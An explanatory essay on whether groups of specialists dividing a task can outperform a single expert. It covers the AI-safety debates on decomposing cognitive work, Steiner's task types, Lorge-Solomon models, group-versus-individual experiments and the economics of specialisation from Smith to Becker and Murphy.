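# Can a Group of People Outperform a Single Expert? When Dividing the Work Helps

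## The claim and what counts as outperforming

Division of labour means giving different people different parts of a task, rather than having them all work on the whole. A common claim is that several specialists who work in parallel and then combine their partial solutions can outperform one expert who has the same amount of time. Hardly anyone doubts this for building cars or running a hospital, but it is less certain for hard thinking. Someone who designs a machine or drafts a contract may need to keep the whole problem in mind, because the solution to a difficulty in one part often lies in another part.

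Psychologists, economists, software engineers and sociologists of science have gathered most of the evidence. The question also matters to people in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, because some proposals for building trustworthy AI assume that a group of limited workers can do the thinking of a very capable one.

A group can outperform a person without dividing a problem. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one therapist can, with each working independently. It also mentions friends at a trivia night, who may answer more questions together than any of them would alone. They pool what they know, but each friend hears every question, so they don't divide the work. A hospital comes closer to dividing a problem, at least when a surgeon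 and an anaesthetist treat the same patient, because each does a part that the other depends on.

### The dispute in AI safety

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a small project could build an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Much of the argument was about whether progress comes from one very good mind or from many ordinary ones.

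Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1962, Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By Hanson's account, the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

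Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that people "don't really add that way". He said that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers but nowhere near twice the progress, though he gave no figures for this. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. He concluded that enlarging a single brain achieves far more than letting two brains talk to each other in words. The chimpanzee comparison can also support the opposite view, because Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture, meaning many people passing on what they have learned.

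If Hanson was right, rival projects would keep borrowing from one another and none would get far ahead. If Yudkowsky was right, the first project to build a good enough mind might get far ahead of all the others, and everyone would then have to live with whatever aims that mind had. Parts of the two positions are more compatible than the debate suggests, because many people can outperform one even when each of them adds little. Hanson compared one team with the rest of the world, which has vastly more working hours available, while Yudkowsky was talking about how little each extra person adds.

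In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's objections to a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, along with Christiano's replies. Christiano wanted to start with weak agents that do nothing dangerous, combine many of them into a more capable system, train a new agent to imitate that system, and repeat the process. In the version they had discussed, each worker lasts a single day and nobody has a picture of the whole. The attraction is that people might have grounds to trust the system because they had grounds to trust its parts. Yudkowsky doubted that such workers could get far without running some larger program that none of them understood. Christiano called this "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work". Decomposition, also called factorization, is breaking a problem into subproblems whose answers somebody can combine.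 He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding and testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reopened the question in 2022 with an attack that he labelled one-sided. He argued that anyone who has worked at a technology company already knows that people are bad at splitting intellectual problems. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and works with a lawyer who knows the law. He expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually end up with a much better contract than the pair. He also pointed to an experiment in which people passed math problems along in short turns, which is covered in *solving math problems by relay*.

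One critic replied that start-ups from the Y Combinator programme sell for sums roughly in proportion to their number of employees. Wentworth thought this reversed cause and effect: companies hire because they have become valuable, and Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Wei Dai raised a harder objection. In economic theory, much of the inefficiency of firms comes from people inside them wanting different things, so the failures of firms may be a poor guide to a group whose members all want the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Neither man had measured anything, and the question remained unresolved.

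The two sides agreed more about small teams than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wentworth allowed that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. Rohin Shah, who defended decomposition against him, had predicted before anyone played the relay that its short turns would make the harder problems nearly hopeless. They disagreed mainly about large organisations in which each person does very little.

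Wentworth was also testing a much stronger claim than the ordinary one that some problems can be divided, which assembly lines already prove. A manager deciding whether to divide up a particular project needs only that project to be divisible. But making AI safe by decomposition requires dividing every subproblem, and the plan may fail if there is even one that nobody can divide without missing something crucial.

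### Two meanings of "the same time"

The claim that a group beats an expert "given the same time" can refer to elapsed time or to person-hours, which are the hours everyone works added together. Five people who work from nine to five use eight hours of elapsed time and forty person-hours. A firm with a deadline cares about elapsed time, while whoever pays the wages, or has only a few capable people to assign, cares about person-hours.

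Giving the group and the expert the same elapsed time favors the group. A hundred people can get more done in a month than one person can, if only because they spend a hundred times the hours. Wentworth added that the group can also do whatever one member could do alone in a month, by letting that member do the whole job, though he noted that real groups often fail to think of this. So a group that includes the expert need never lose on elapsed time, but winning that way doesn't show that dividing the work helps. The claim is meaningful only if nobody does most of the work. Wentworth also required that each person do only a small and simple piece, because the AI proposals he was attacking depend on it, but the general claim doesn't need that condition.

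Equal person-hours is a much harsher standard for the group. Splitting a job does not by itself remove any of the work, and it adds the time people spend explaining things to one another. One participant in the 2022 exchange guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, a team of 100 finishes ten times as fast as one person but uses ten times the person-hours. The guess rests on very little evidence, but it fairly illustrates how a team can be much faster than one person and also much more expensive in wages.

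### Four baselines

"Outperforming" needs an opponent as well as a clock, and people who disagree about groups often have different opponents in mind.

The easiest standard to beat is the average score the group's members would get if each worked alone. AI Impacts concluded from an incomplete look at the literature that groups often outperform individuals of similar average ability. That is useful if the alternative to a group is a member picked at random, but it has little bearing on whether the group would beat someone good at the task.

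A second baseline is the group's best member, the person who does best alone over a run of problems. It is the natural comparison when a manager could give the whole job to that person. The comparison slightly favors the best member, since people may not know beforehand who that is, so a group that only matches its best member can still be worth having.

Another comparison is with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone, scored by the best result among them. Four people have four chances to find an answer, so a group of four will look cleverer than one person even if its members never help each other. A nominal group of four has the same number of chances and spends the same person-hours on the problem, so any remaining difference comes from how the real group's members interact. The nominal group does have one unearned advantage, because the experimenter picks out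 its best answer, while a real group has to recognise its best answer for itself.

The last opponent is an outside expert, who does not belong to the group and may be better than anyone in it, as in some chess games between a group and a single player. The claim about specialists and an expert is usually about this opponent. An outside expert's place in the ranking depends on which expert is chosen.

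Suppose that four people, each working alone, solve 50, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a set of puzzles. The average member solves 30 per cent and the best member 50. If their successes are independent, the chance that all four fail on a given puzzle is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.22, so the nominal group, which takes the best of the four separate answers, solves about 78 per cent. If the four solve 60 per cent when they work together, they double their average member's score and beat their best member, but they do worse than the nominal group and worse than an outside expert who solves 80 per cent.

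### The argument in four premises

The case for dividing the work rests on four premises, all of which have to hold for the same problem:

1. The problem splits into parts that different people can work on at the same time.
2. Specialists do the parts faster or better than the expert would.
3. What the specialists need from one another costs less to communicate than the split gains.
4. Somebody can join the parts into one solution and catch the errors.

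How much each premise matters depends on whether we measure elapsed time or person-hours. In elapsed time, a group with no special skill can outperform an expert simply because the problem splits, provided that communicating and combining the results don't take up the time saved. In person-hours, splitting alone saves nothing, so the whole advantage has to come from the specialists being better at their parts. The participants in the AI safety debate mostly addressed different premises. Wentworth's claim that some crucial subproblem will not be divisible challenges the first. Yudkowsky's remark about two brains that can only exchange words concerns the third, as does Wentworth's example of the business owner and the lawyer.

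In a made-up example, an expert needs 40 hours for a job. Five people, each as fast as the expert, split the work evenly, and every pair must talk for one hour. Each person has 8 hours of work and 4 hours of conversation, so the group finishes in 12 hours. (Only two pairs can talk at once, so whoever is left out works during that hour.) The group takes less than a third of the expert's time but uses 60 person-hours, 50% more than the expert.

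If specialisation doubles everyone's speed, each member's share of the work falls to 4 hours, while their conversations still take 4. The group finishes in 8 hours, five times as fast as the expert, and uses the same total of 40 person-hours. More generally, if each member works at *s* times the expert's speed and each pair talks for *c* hours, the group needs 8/*s* + 4*c* hours of elapsed time and 40/*s* + 20*c* person-hours.

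The formulas show that a group can beat the expert on elapsed time but lose on equal person-hours. With no gain from specialisation, each pair could talk for nearly eight hours and the group would still finish before the expert. With an hour of talk per pair, even five people who work at half the expert's speed would finish in 20 hours, though they would use 100 person-hours. But if five people who each work at the expert's speed share the expert's 40 hours, they have 8 hours each, spend half of that talking and leave half the job undone. Specialisation would have to double their speed for them to match the expert.

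The nominal group does worst in this example. Each of its five people attempts the whole job alone, which takes 40 hours, so none of them has finished by the 12-hour deadline, and adding more people working alone would not help. A test made of short puzzles will tend to miss the advantage that dividing the work has on long jobs.

These figures assume that the job splits evenly and that the parts fit together at the first attempt. Suppose instead that one member misunderstands a colleague, nobody notices until the end, and that member has to redo a whole part. The five equals then need 20 hours and 68 person-hours. The specialists need 12 hours, still far less than the expert, but their total work rises to 44 person-hours, which is now more than the expert needs alone.

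## Groups compared with their best member in experiments

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century without agreeing on which does better. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues describe the conflicting results in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*. In some experiments groups do better because their members share the effort, pass on good solutions or catch one another's mistakes. In others they do worse than their members would alone, because people slack off, quarrel or agree too quickly. Experimenters chose their tasks, group sizes and time limits independently, so when two results conflict it is hard to tell which choice caused the difference. The task is an obvious possible cause, and the social psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of tasks remains a common starting point.

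### Steiner's task types

Steiner sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine into the group's result. In an additive task, the result is the sum of those contributions. If four people can fill 100, 80, 60 and 40 envelopes an hour, together they could fill 280, so the group outperforms its best member unless it loses nearly two thirds of that capacity.

In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any member does, as when one person solves a riddle for everyone. On a single riddle, the group can do no better than the member who does best on it. Over a series of riddles, it can beat the member with the best overall record, because different members solve different riddles. The group can at most match the nominal group's score, which counts every riddle that at least one member solves working alone.

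In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. Climbers roped together move at the pace of the slowest, so the party cannot go faster than its best climber, however well its members cooperate.

Steiner also distinguished tasks by whether they can be divided. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) describes his unitary tasks as needing a single skill and having no smaller subtasks, and his divisible tasks as splitting readily into subtasks that different people can perform, usually with different skills. A group's performance on a divisible task depends on who does which part. Suppose a report needs calculations and prose. Ann takes two hours over the calculations and six over the prose, while Ben takes six over the calculations and two over the prose, so either of them alone needs eight hours. If each does the part they are good at, they finish in two hours and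 use four person-hours. If they swap parts, they finish in six hours and use twelve person-hours, which is still quicker than one person working alone but costs half as much again in wages.

The classification can be used to calculate what a group could achieve. Steiner called the shortfall from that figure process loss, and attributed it to poor coordination and to people not trying as hard as they would alone. If the four envelope-fillers manage 230 an hour together, their process loss is 50, but they still beat their best member by a wide margin. A roped party with no process loss will still be slower than its best climber. Comparing a group with its best member is therefore not enough to judge how well the group is working together.

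### The Lorge and Solomon models

In 1955, Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon worked out how often a group should solve a problem that has a right answer if discussion only let members use each other's answers. Their two models differ in what the members can share.

In the one-solver model the group succeeds if anyone in it solves the whole problem. Let each of *n* people have the same chance *p* of solving it alone. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if their failures are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The group's chance is therefore

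P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3 and four people, P is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The nominal group in the earlier example did slightly better, at 78 per cent, because its members, who averaged 30 per cent, differed in ability.

In the stage model, the problem has *s* equally hard stages, and the members share partial solutions as they go. Someone who solves the whole problem with probability *p* has to get every stage right, so if the stages are independent the chance of getting any one of them is *p*^(1/*s*). The chance that at least one of *n* people gets a particular stage is 1 − (1 − *p*^(1/*s*))^*n*, and the group needs this to happen *s* times:

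P = [1 − (1 − *p*^(1/*s*))^*n*]^*s*

If a problem has two stages and *p* = 0.3, each person has a 0.55 chance of passing each stage. The chance that all four fail a given stage is 0.04, so the group has a 0.96 chance of passing that stage and a 0.92 chance of passing both.

The extra success comes from problems that no member would have solved alone. One person gets through the opening stage and is then stuck, while a colleague who could have finished the problem never got past the beginning. Together they solve it. This kind of rescue matters most when the problem is hard, as the chances for a group of four show:

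| One person's chance | One-solver model | Stage model, two stages | Stage model, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

On a problem that one person in a hundred can solve, four people working separately will almost always fail, but if the problem has four stages and they share their progress, they will succeed more than a third of the time.

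Both models rest on strong assumptions, including that the stages are independent, so someone who fails at one may well succeed at another. If anyone who can do one stage can do them all, sharing partial solutions adds nothing and the group falls back to 0.76.

The group must also recognise a correct stage when a member produces one. In the two-stage example, a group that recognises nine out of ten correct stages, and otherwise carries on from a wrong one, succeeds with probability (0.9 × 0.96)², or about 0.75, which is slightly below the nominal group's 0.76.

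The one-solver formula can also mislead because problems vary in difficulty. An average success rate of 30 per cent could mean that everyone has a 60 per cent chance on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Four people working separately would then solve about 49 per cent of the problems between them, but the formula, using the average, gives 76 per cent. An experimenter who compared a real group with the formula might report a large process loss where none occurred. Comparing the group with the actual answers of people who worked alone on the same problems avoids this error.

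In the models, the group also has four times the person-hours of one person. A single solver with four times as long, who could make four independent attempts at each stage, would reach the same 0.92. Real people rarely make independent attempts, because they tend to repeat their mistakes. On this account, colleagues help mainly because they make different mistakes from one another.

### What happened when people worked together

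In 1932 Marjorie Shaw timed individuals and groups of four on spatial and logical puzzles and on tasks such as arranging a set of words to complete a text. AI Impacts reports that the groups did substantially better on every problem anyone solved, mostly because they succeeded much more often. On the two problems nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Shaw's groups thus seemed to benefit from members checking each other's ideas.

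Groups' higher scores alone do not show that talking helped. If individuals solve a puzzle 10 per cent of the time, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. The rejected suggestions are more direct evidence of checking, though they come from problems the groups failed to solve.

Two other early studies in the same survey suggest limits to the advantage of groups. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs.

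Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues at the University of Illinois held groups to a harder standard in 2006. They had 760 students work alone or in groups of two to five on letters-to-numbers problems, in which each letter stands for a digit and the solver works out the code by trying sums written in letters. Fischetti reports in *Better Than Individuals* that groups of three, four and five outperformed the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs only matched two people working separately.

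Because the comparison is with nominal groups, this is strong evidence that working together can help. However, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, even though both of the Lorge and Solomon models predict that each added member should raise the group's chances. The larger groups either did not need what the extra members contributed or lost it in the process, so they used more person-hours without getting better results.

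In both of these experiments the answer was either right or wrong. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) used a task with better and worse answers. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and there were rules, such as that two particular students could not share a room or live next to each other. The experiment varied the task's complexity by changing the number of students, rooms and rules, which kept the type of task the same.

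On complex versions of the task, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient (in score relative to time taken) than the most efficient one. On simple versions they had no such advantage. The groups' solutions got worse as the task became more complex, but the Computational Social Science Lab at Penn explains that the gain in speed outweighed the loss in quality. Duncan Watts, one of the experimenters, told Knowledge@Wharton (2021) that on a complex task teams did almost as well as the best individual, and much more quickly, because they generated more solutions and explored a wider range.

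So a manager who wants the highest possible score should give a complex room plan to the best individual, if she knows who that is. If she needs a good plan soon, she should use the group. Efficiency here is measured in elapsed time. To match its best member per person-hour, a group of three would have to be three times as efficient as that member, which is much harder than being somewhat more efficient.

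In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) adapted the same room-assignment task and seemed to find the reverse. They tested 85 people, mostly students, either alone or in groups of three who talked over video. The simple version had six students to assign to four rooms under two rules, and the complex one had eight students, six rooms and eight rules. On the simple version, groups scored 100 per cent of the available points and individuals scored 94 per cent. On the complex version, groups scored 90 per cent and individuals scored 94 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance.

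Nederhand and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2021 experiment and suggest that video may be a worse medium for groups than typed chat, which the earlier groups had used. The conflict may be smaller than they think, because the 2021 groups' advantage was mainly in speed. Nederhand and colleagues did not measure time, so they could not have detected whether the 2026 groups also worked faster on the complex version. The evidence is also thin. Each group condition had only 21 people in seven groups, and the analysis counted the three members of each group separately although they had produced one joint answer.

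Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, tested pairs on work that volunteers really do. The 195 participants looked at photographs from automatic cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. For each one, they had to say whether it showed any animals, which species, how many, what the animals were doing and whether any were young. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. Identifying the species was the hardest part, with 52 options.

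Participants first spent half an hour classifying photographs alone. Some practised on a wide range of animals, and others only on eight kinds of antelope that look much alike. Everyone then took a 45-minute test classifying antelope photographs, either alone or in a pair. A pair could have two people with general training, two with antelope training, or one of each.

The pairs were slower throughout, and by the last third of the test, people working alone had improved their pace significantly more than pairs with the corresponding training. In that last third, antelope-trained people working alone named species 40 per cent more accurately than at the start of their training, while pairs of antelope-trained people had improved by 24 per cent. Adding a second trained person therefore made the result worse. But pairs with one antelope-trained and one generally trained member named species more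 accurately than generally trained people did, alone or together. On the easier questions, such as counting the animals, working in pairs made no consistent difference to accuracy.

Straub and colleagues conclude that trained people should usually work alone, and that mixed pairs make sense when accuracy matters more than speed and training everyone is impossible. They call the antelope-trained participants experts, but these participants had only half an hour of practice, and nobody in the experiment reported real expertise in zoology. The result is better evidence about the effect of a little relevant training than about what a specialist with years of experience would add.

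### Why the results differ

One reason is demonstrability, which is how easily someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out conditions for it in 1986. The members need a shared system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and enough information to reach a solution. Someone who can solve the problem must have the time and motivation to do so, and the others must be able to recognise the solution when it is explained. When all these conditions hold, Laughlin said that "truth wins", meaning that one correct member is enough to convince the whole group.

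A letters-to-numbers code meets these conditions well because anyone in the group can check a proposed code against the sums. Identifying an antelope from a photograph does not meet them, because if one partner says kudu and the other says nyala, neither can prove it. Without feedback, they also cannot learn which of them to trust, so they may talk for some time without becoming more accurate.

When members cannot tell which answer is right, adding people can make a group do worse. *The more the merrier?*, a study of people solving strategic problems in nominal groups, concludes that large groups might not be preferable when a problem is complex and its answer hard to demonstrate. Arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of finding the right answer and otherwise chooses the same tempting wrong one. If the group recognises the right answer whenever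 a member finds it, three people succeed 78 per cent of the time and nine people 99 per cent. If they can only vote, three people succeed 35 per cent of the time and nine people 27 per cent, both below the 40 per cent for one person deciding alone.

The studies also disagree partly because they compared groups with different individuals. Shaw compared groups of four with single individuals, while Laughlin compared groups with the best of an equal number of people. Nederhand and colleagues used the average individual. If they had used the best of three, their groups would have looked even worse on the complex rooms, where the average individual already outscored the groups by four points.

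Straub and colleagues compared each pair's accuracy with the average of what its two members had achieved alone at the start. They compared its pace with the sum of the members' individual paces, because two people working separately can get through twice as many photographs. A pair that examines every photograph together at the speed of one person therefore appears to have lost half its pace. This standard is fair for an employer, who pays both people, but the pairs' poor results on pace do not prove that they were slower than one person.

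The comparison also depends on whether the score counts speed, because discussion takes time even when it improves an answer. Straub's mixed pairs named species more accurately than generally trained individuals did, but they were slow enough that the number of correct answers per minute was about the same. In the room-assignment experiment, speed was the groups' strength. This may be because a complex room plan has many possible arrangements and a group can try more of them in a given time, while a second person looking at a photograph of an antelope sees little that the first person missed.

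That would also explain why complexity helped groups with room plans. But a later experiment that compared many different tasks showed that groups do not always do better on complex ones.

### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

*The Task Space*, published in 2026, comes closest so far to testing all these explanations at once. The researchers collected 102 tasks from published experiments. Online workers rated the tasks on 23 features, such as whether a task has an objectively correct answer and whether it is useful for members to work on separate parts, and the researchers coded one more feature themselves. They then chose 20 of the tasks, made three versions of each at different levels of complexity, and gave them to 193 people working alone, 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. They formed nominal groups by randomly drawing people who had worked alone on the same version of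 a task.

The interacting groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93 per cent of the conditions, but outperformed its best member in only 26 per cent. Each condition was one task at one level of complexity with one group size. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better.

These figures explain much of the conflict in the older literature. Researchers who compared groups with an average person would nearly always conclude that groups are better, while those who compared them with the best person would usually conclude the opposite. In the room-assignment task, groups did better than a random individual but not better than the best one. Their lead over a random individual also grew as the task became more complex, as it did in the 2021 study. But in Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they pop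 up, added complexity made groups do worse relative to individuals.

The researchers also fitted their model to 15 of the tasks and tested how well it predicted how groups would do on the other five. A conventional scheme that puts each task into a single category, such as generating ideas or solving problems, predicted the results no better than ignoring the task altogether. The full set of ratings predicted them considerably better.

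Demonstrable correctness was the most useful feature. The model lost more accuracy when the researchers shuffled the ratings for it across tasks than when they shuffled those for any other feature. Groups did particularly well at unscrambling words, where everyone can see that an answer is right, and particularly badly at moral reasoning. In a cleaner comparison, between two creative tasks, groups beat the best individual at constructing words from a set of letters but not at writing advertisements. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is a word, so the members can produce as many words as possible, while a group writing an advertisement spends its time debating whether it is any good.

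Word construction also shows why beating the best individual can be a modest achievement. The members' words add up, so the task is largely additive in Steiner's sense, and a group of six should easily beat any one person. In a similar task, sorting foods into categories, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people as good as that individual, working separately and never repeating each other, would have produced three times as many. The researchers concede that it may not be worth having people interact on such tasks.

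Tasks that split readily into parts also favoured groups, but this feature mattered much less than demonstrable correctness. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the model's error in predicting whether groups would beat the best individual, against about 20 per cent for demonstrable correctness. This weakly supports the idea that dividing the work helps. The researchers did not vary one feature while holding the others fixed, so tasks that split easily may have suited groups for some other reason. The ratings also show only whether people thought a task could usefully be divided, not whether the groups actually divided it.

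### Groups that did not divide the work

These experiments mostly test whether several people working on the whole of a problem are better than one, because most of the groups did not divide the work. Laughlin's students all worked on the same code. Straub's pairs looked at each photograph together while one of them entered the answers, although they could have halved the work by taking alternate photographs. Even in the stage model, all four people attempt every stage and then share what they have found.

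Dividing the stages among the group's members saves time but can lower the chance of success. In the same two-stage problem, each person has a 0.55 chance of solving either stage. If neither stage requires the answer to the other, two people can work on each stage at the same time. Each pair solves its stage with probability 1 − 0.45², or about 0.80, so the group solves the whole problem with probability 0.64. This is lower than the 0.92 for four people who all attempt both stages and share their answers, and lower than the 0.76 for four who share nothing. However, the group finishes in half the elapsed time and uses half the person-hours.

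Dividing the work makes a group of ordinary members faster but less reliable. Each member has fewer colleagues to help when they fail, and the experiments suggest that on problems with demonstrable answers, this help is much of what makes groups useful.

Dividing the work could help more if the members were specialists. If each person had a 0.8 chance at the stage they took on, instead of 0.55, each pair would succeed with probability 0.96 and the group with probability 0.92. The divided group would then have the same chance of success as the undivided group, in half the time. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because laboratory tasks are usually short and need almost no training. Straub's mixed pairs are the closest example, but the trained partner was simply better at antelopes, and neither partner had a part of the work that the other could not do.

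## What specialisation adds

Workshops, patent records and scientific papers offer better evidence about specialists than laboratory tasks do. Specialists can help a group through practice, because people who repeat a narrow task get faster at it, and through comparative advantage, when a slower worker frees a faster one's time. Both save time on work that an expert could do alone. Specialists can also know more between them than any one person has time to learn, which lets a group do work that no single person could.

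### Practice and the pin factory

In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), reproduced by Econlib as *Of the Division of Labor*, Adam Smith used the example of a pin factory. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it, pointing it and fitting the head. Smith had seen ten poorly equipped men share these operations and make about twelve pounds of pins a day. At four thousand pins to the pound, that is 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. He thought that an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one. By his figures, dividing the work multiplied output per person by at least 240, and perhaps by 4,800.

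The comparison favours the group because Smith's lone worker has never learned the trade or how to use its machines. Smith did not say how many pins a trained pin-maker could produce alone, so we cannot use his example to compare the group with an expert.

His figures for nails come closer. A smith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, one who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. Full-time practice made the boys between two and three times as fast as a competent generalist. But each boy did all the work on a nail himself, blowing the bellows, heating the iron and forging every part. A lone expert who makes nothing but nails has the same advantage, so practice favours a group only when the job is too varied for one person to practise all of it.

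Smith attributed the gain from dividing work to greater dexterity, less time lost changing tasks, and the invention of machines by people who concentrate on one operation. He believed that dividing learning into branches also improved dexterity and saved time, and so increased the quantity of science.

Specialisation also improves dexterity in mental work, but the practice is less repetitive. A pin-maker repeats the same motion all day, while someone who meets exactly the same intellectual problem twice can reuse the answer. A tax lawyer therefore practises a type of problem, and the gain depends on how much the cases have in common.

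Specialists save time by not changing tasks, but this benefit applies less to intellectual work. Smith's country weaver loses time walking between his loom and his field, and a man who changes jobs "commonly saunters a little" before he settles to the new one. People who switch between intellectual problems also need time to get back into each one. But while a pin-maker can pass on a piece of cut wire without explaining it, a colleague who takes over a problem has to learn what others have already worked out.

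To show how specialisation can lead workers to invent machines, Smith told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play. An analyst who writes a program to do a tedious calculation does much the same. However, Smith also credited some inventions to people who observe everything and combine ideas from distant subjects, and narrow specialisation may make such inventions less likely.

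### Comparative advantage

An expert who is better than everyone else at every part of a job can still gain from help. Suppose an editor takes two hours to write a section of a handbook and one hour to check it, while her assistant takes ten hours to write one and two to check it. The editor could check two sections in the time she needs to write one, while the assistant could check five in the time he needs to write one. So the editor has a comparative advantage in writing and the assistant has one in checking, although he is slower at both.

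Working alone, the editor finishes eight sections in 24 hours. If she writes and her assistant checks each section while she writes the next, they finish in 18 hours but use 32 person-hours. On equal person-hours, comparative advantage alone cannot beat an expert who is faster at everything, because every task she hands over takes longer than it would have taken her. It helps when there is a deadline or when the expert's time is expensive. Here the assistant works 16 hours to save the editor eight, which is worthwhile if her hour costs more than twice his.

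The economists Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that specialising creates most of these differences. They grant that people differ in natural ability, but consider the differences that training produces far more important. If they are right, a manager can create comparative advantages by letting people of similar ability concentrate on different tasks for long enough.

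### The best size for a team

In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out alike. A job consists of many tasks, all of which must be done, and workers divide the time they have for each task between learning it and doing it. In a team of *n* people, each member takes 1/*n* of the tasks and so has *n* times as long for each one. This gives them more time both to learn the task and to use the skill. In the worked version of the model, output per person is proportional to *n*^θ, where θ measures how strongly skill responds to time spent learning. If θ is 0.5, a team four times as large produces twice as much per person.

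If that were the whole story, everyone in a market should join one enormous team. But coordinating specialists costs more as their number grows, so Becker and Murphy subtract a cost:

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

Here *y* is net output per member, *B* is output before coordination costs, *H* is the general knowledge workers have, and *C* is the coordination cost per member. Another member is worth adding as long as *B* rises by more than *C*. The best team size, *n*, is where the two rise at the same rate, or ∂*B*/∂*n* = ∂*C*/∂*n*.

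For a specific case they use *y* = *AH*^γ*n*^θ − λ*n*^β. *A* stands for the level of technology, γ for how much general knowledge helps, λ for how expensive coordination is, and β for how fast that expense grows with the team. As long as β is larger than θ, coordination costs eventually catch up with the gains, and the best size is

*n*\* = (θ*AH*^γ / βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

With the invented values *AH*^γ = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 1, the best team has 25 members:

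| Team size | Output per member before coordination | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member | Net output of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 189 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 1,029 |
| 81 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 729 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing on equal person-hours means comparing net output per member, and by that measure any team of two to 80 people beats one person. For a fixed elapsed time, the team's total output is highest at about 56 members. If coordination takes twice as much effort, the team size with the highest net output per member falls from 25 to about six.

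The lone worker in this model is a generalist with the same ability and general knowledge as everyone else. An exceptional expert who could produce 30 units alone would produce more per person-hour than any team in the table, but a team of nine would produce six times as much as the expert in the same elapsed time.

Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour, since a village cannot keep a specialist busy. Becker and Murphy accept that market size limits specialisation in small towns. But a large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, and enough patients for each to specialise in one childhood disease. Most do not, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to see several doctors to find out. Some do specialise in cancer or liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

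Becker and Murphy ask the same question about the pin factory. If the size of the market limited how far work could be divided, why didn't England's several pin factories merge and divide it further? They answer that merging would have cost more than it gained. They concede that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets, though pins were cheap to ship.

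These examples make the argument plausible, but Becker and Murphy give no figures for coordination costs. They use the term for almost anything that makes specialists hard to combine, including workers who shirk because they get only a small share of the result, members who hold out for a larger share, and misleading messages. A group whose members all want the same thing would still have misunderstandings, but it would avoid much of the shirking and bargaining, as Wei Dai pointed out in the AI safety debate. Becker and Murphy similarly say that families can specialise more easily because their members care about one another.

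Another way to avoid coordination costs is for one person to learn two specialties. Becker and Murphy note that economists increasingly take law degrees and lawyers take economics degrees, while few people qualify in both economics and medicine, because medical training is so much more expensive. Wentworth's business owner who is also an expert in contract law would likewise need a second education, which someone would have to pay for. When a field takes many years to learn, it may be cheaper to pay for specialists to talk to each other.

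### The burden of knowledge

AI Impacts' survey cites a well-known essay about the pencil, which it counts among the things no one person could have produced because making one takes so many separate skills. More work may become like this as knowledge grows. Becker and Murphy report that at most 15 per cent of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, against more than 75 per cent of American doctors in recent years. They think growth in general knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile, and so makes the best team larger. Knowledge cannot be the only influence, because American doctors specialise much more than doctors in Canada and Western Europe, who presumably have access to the same medical research.

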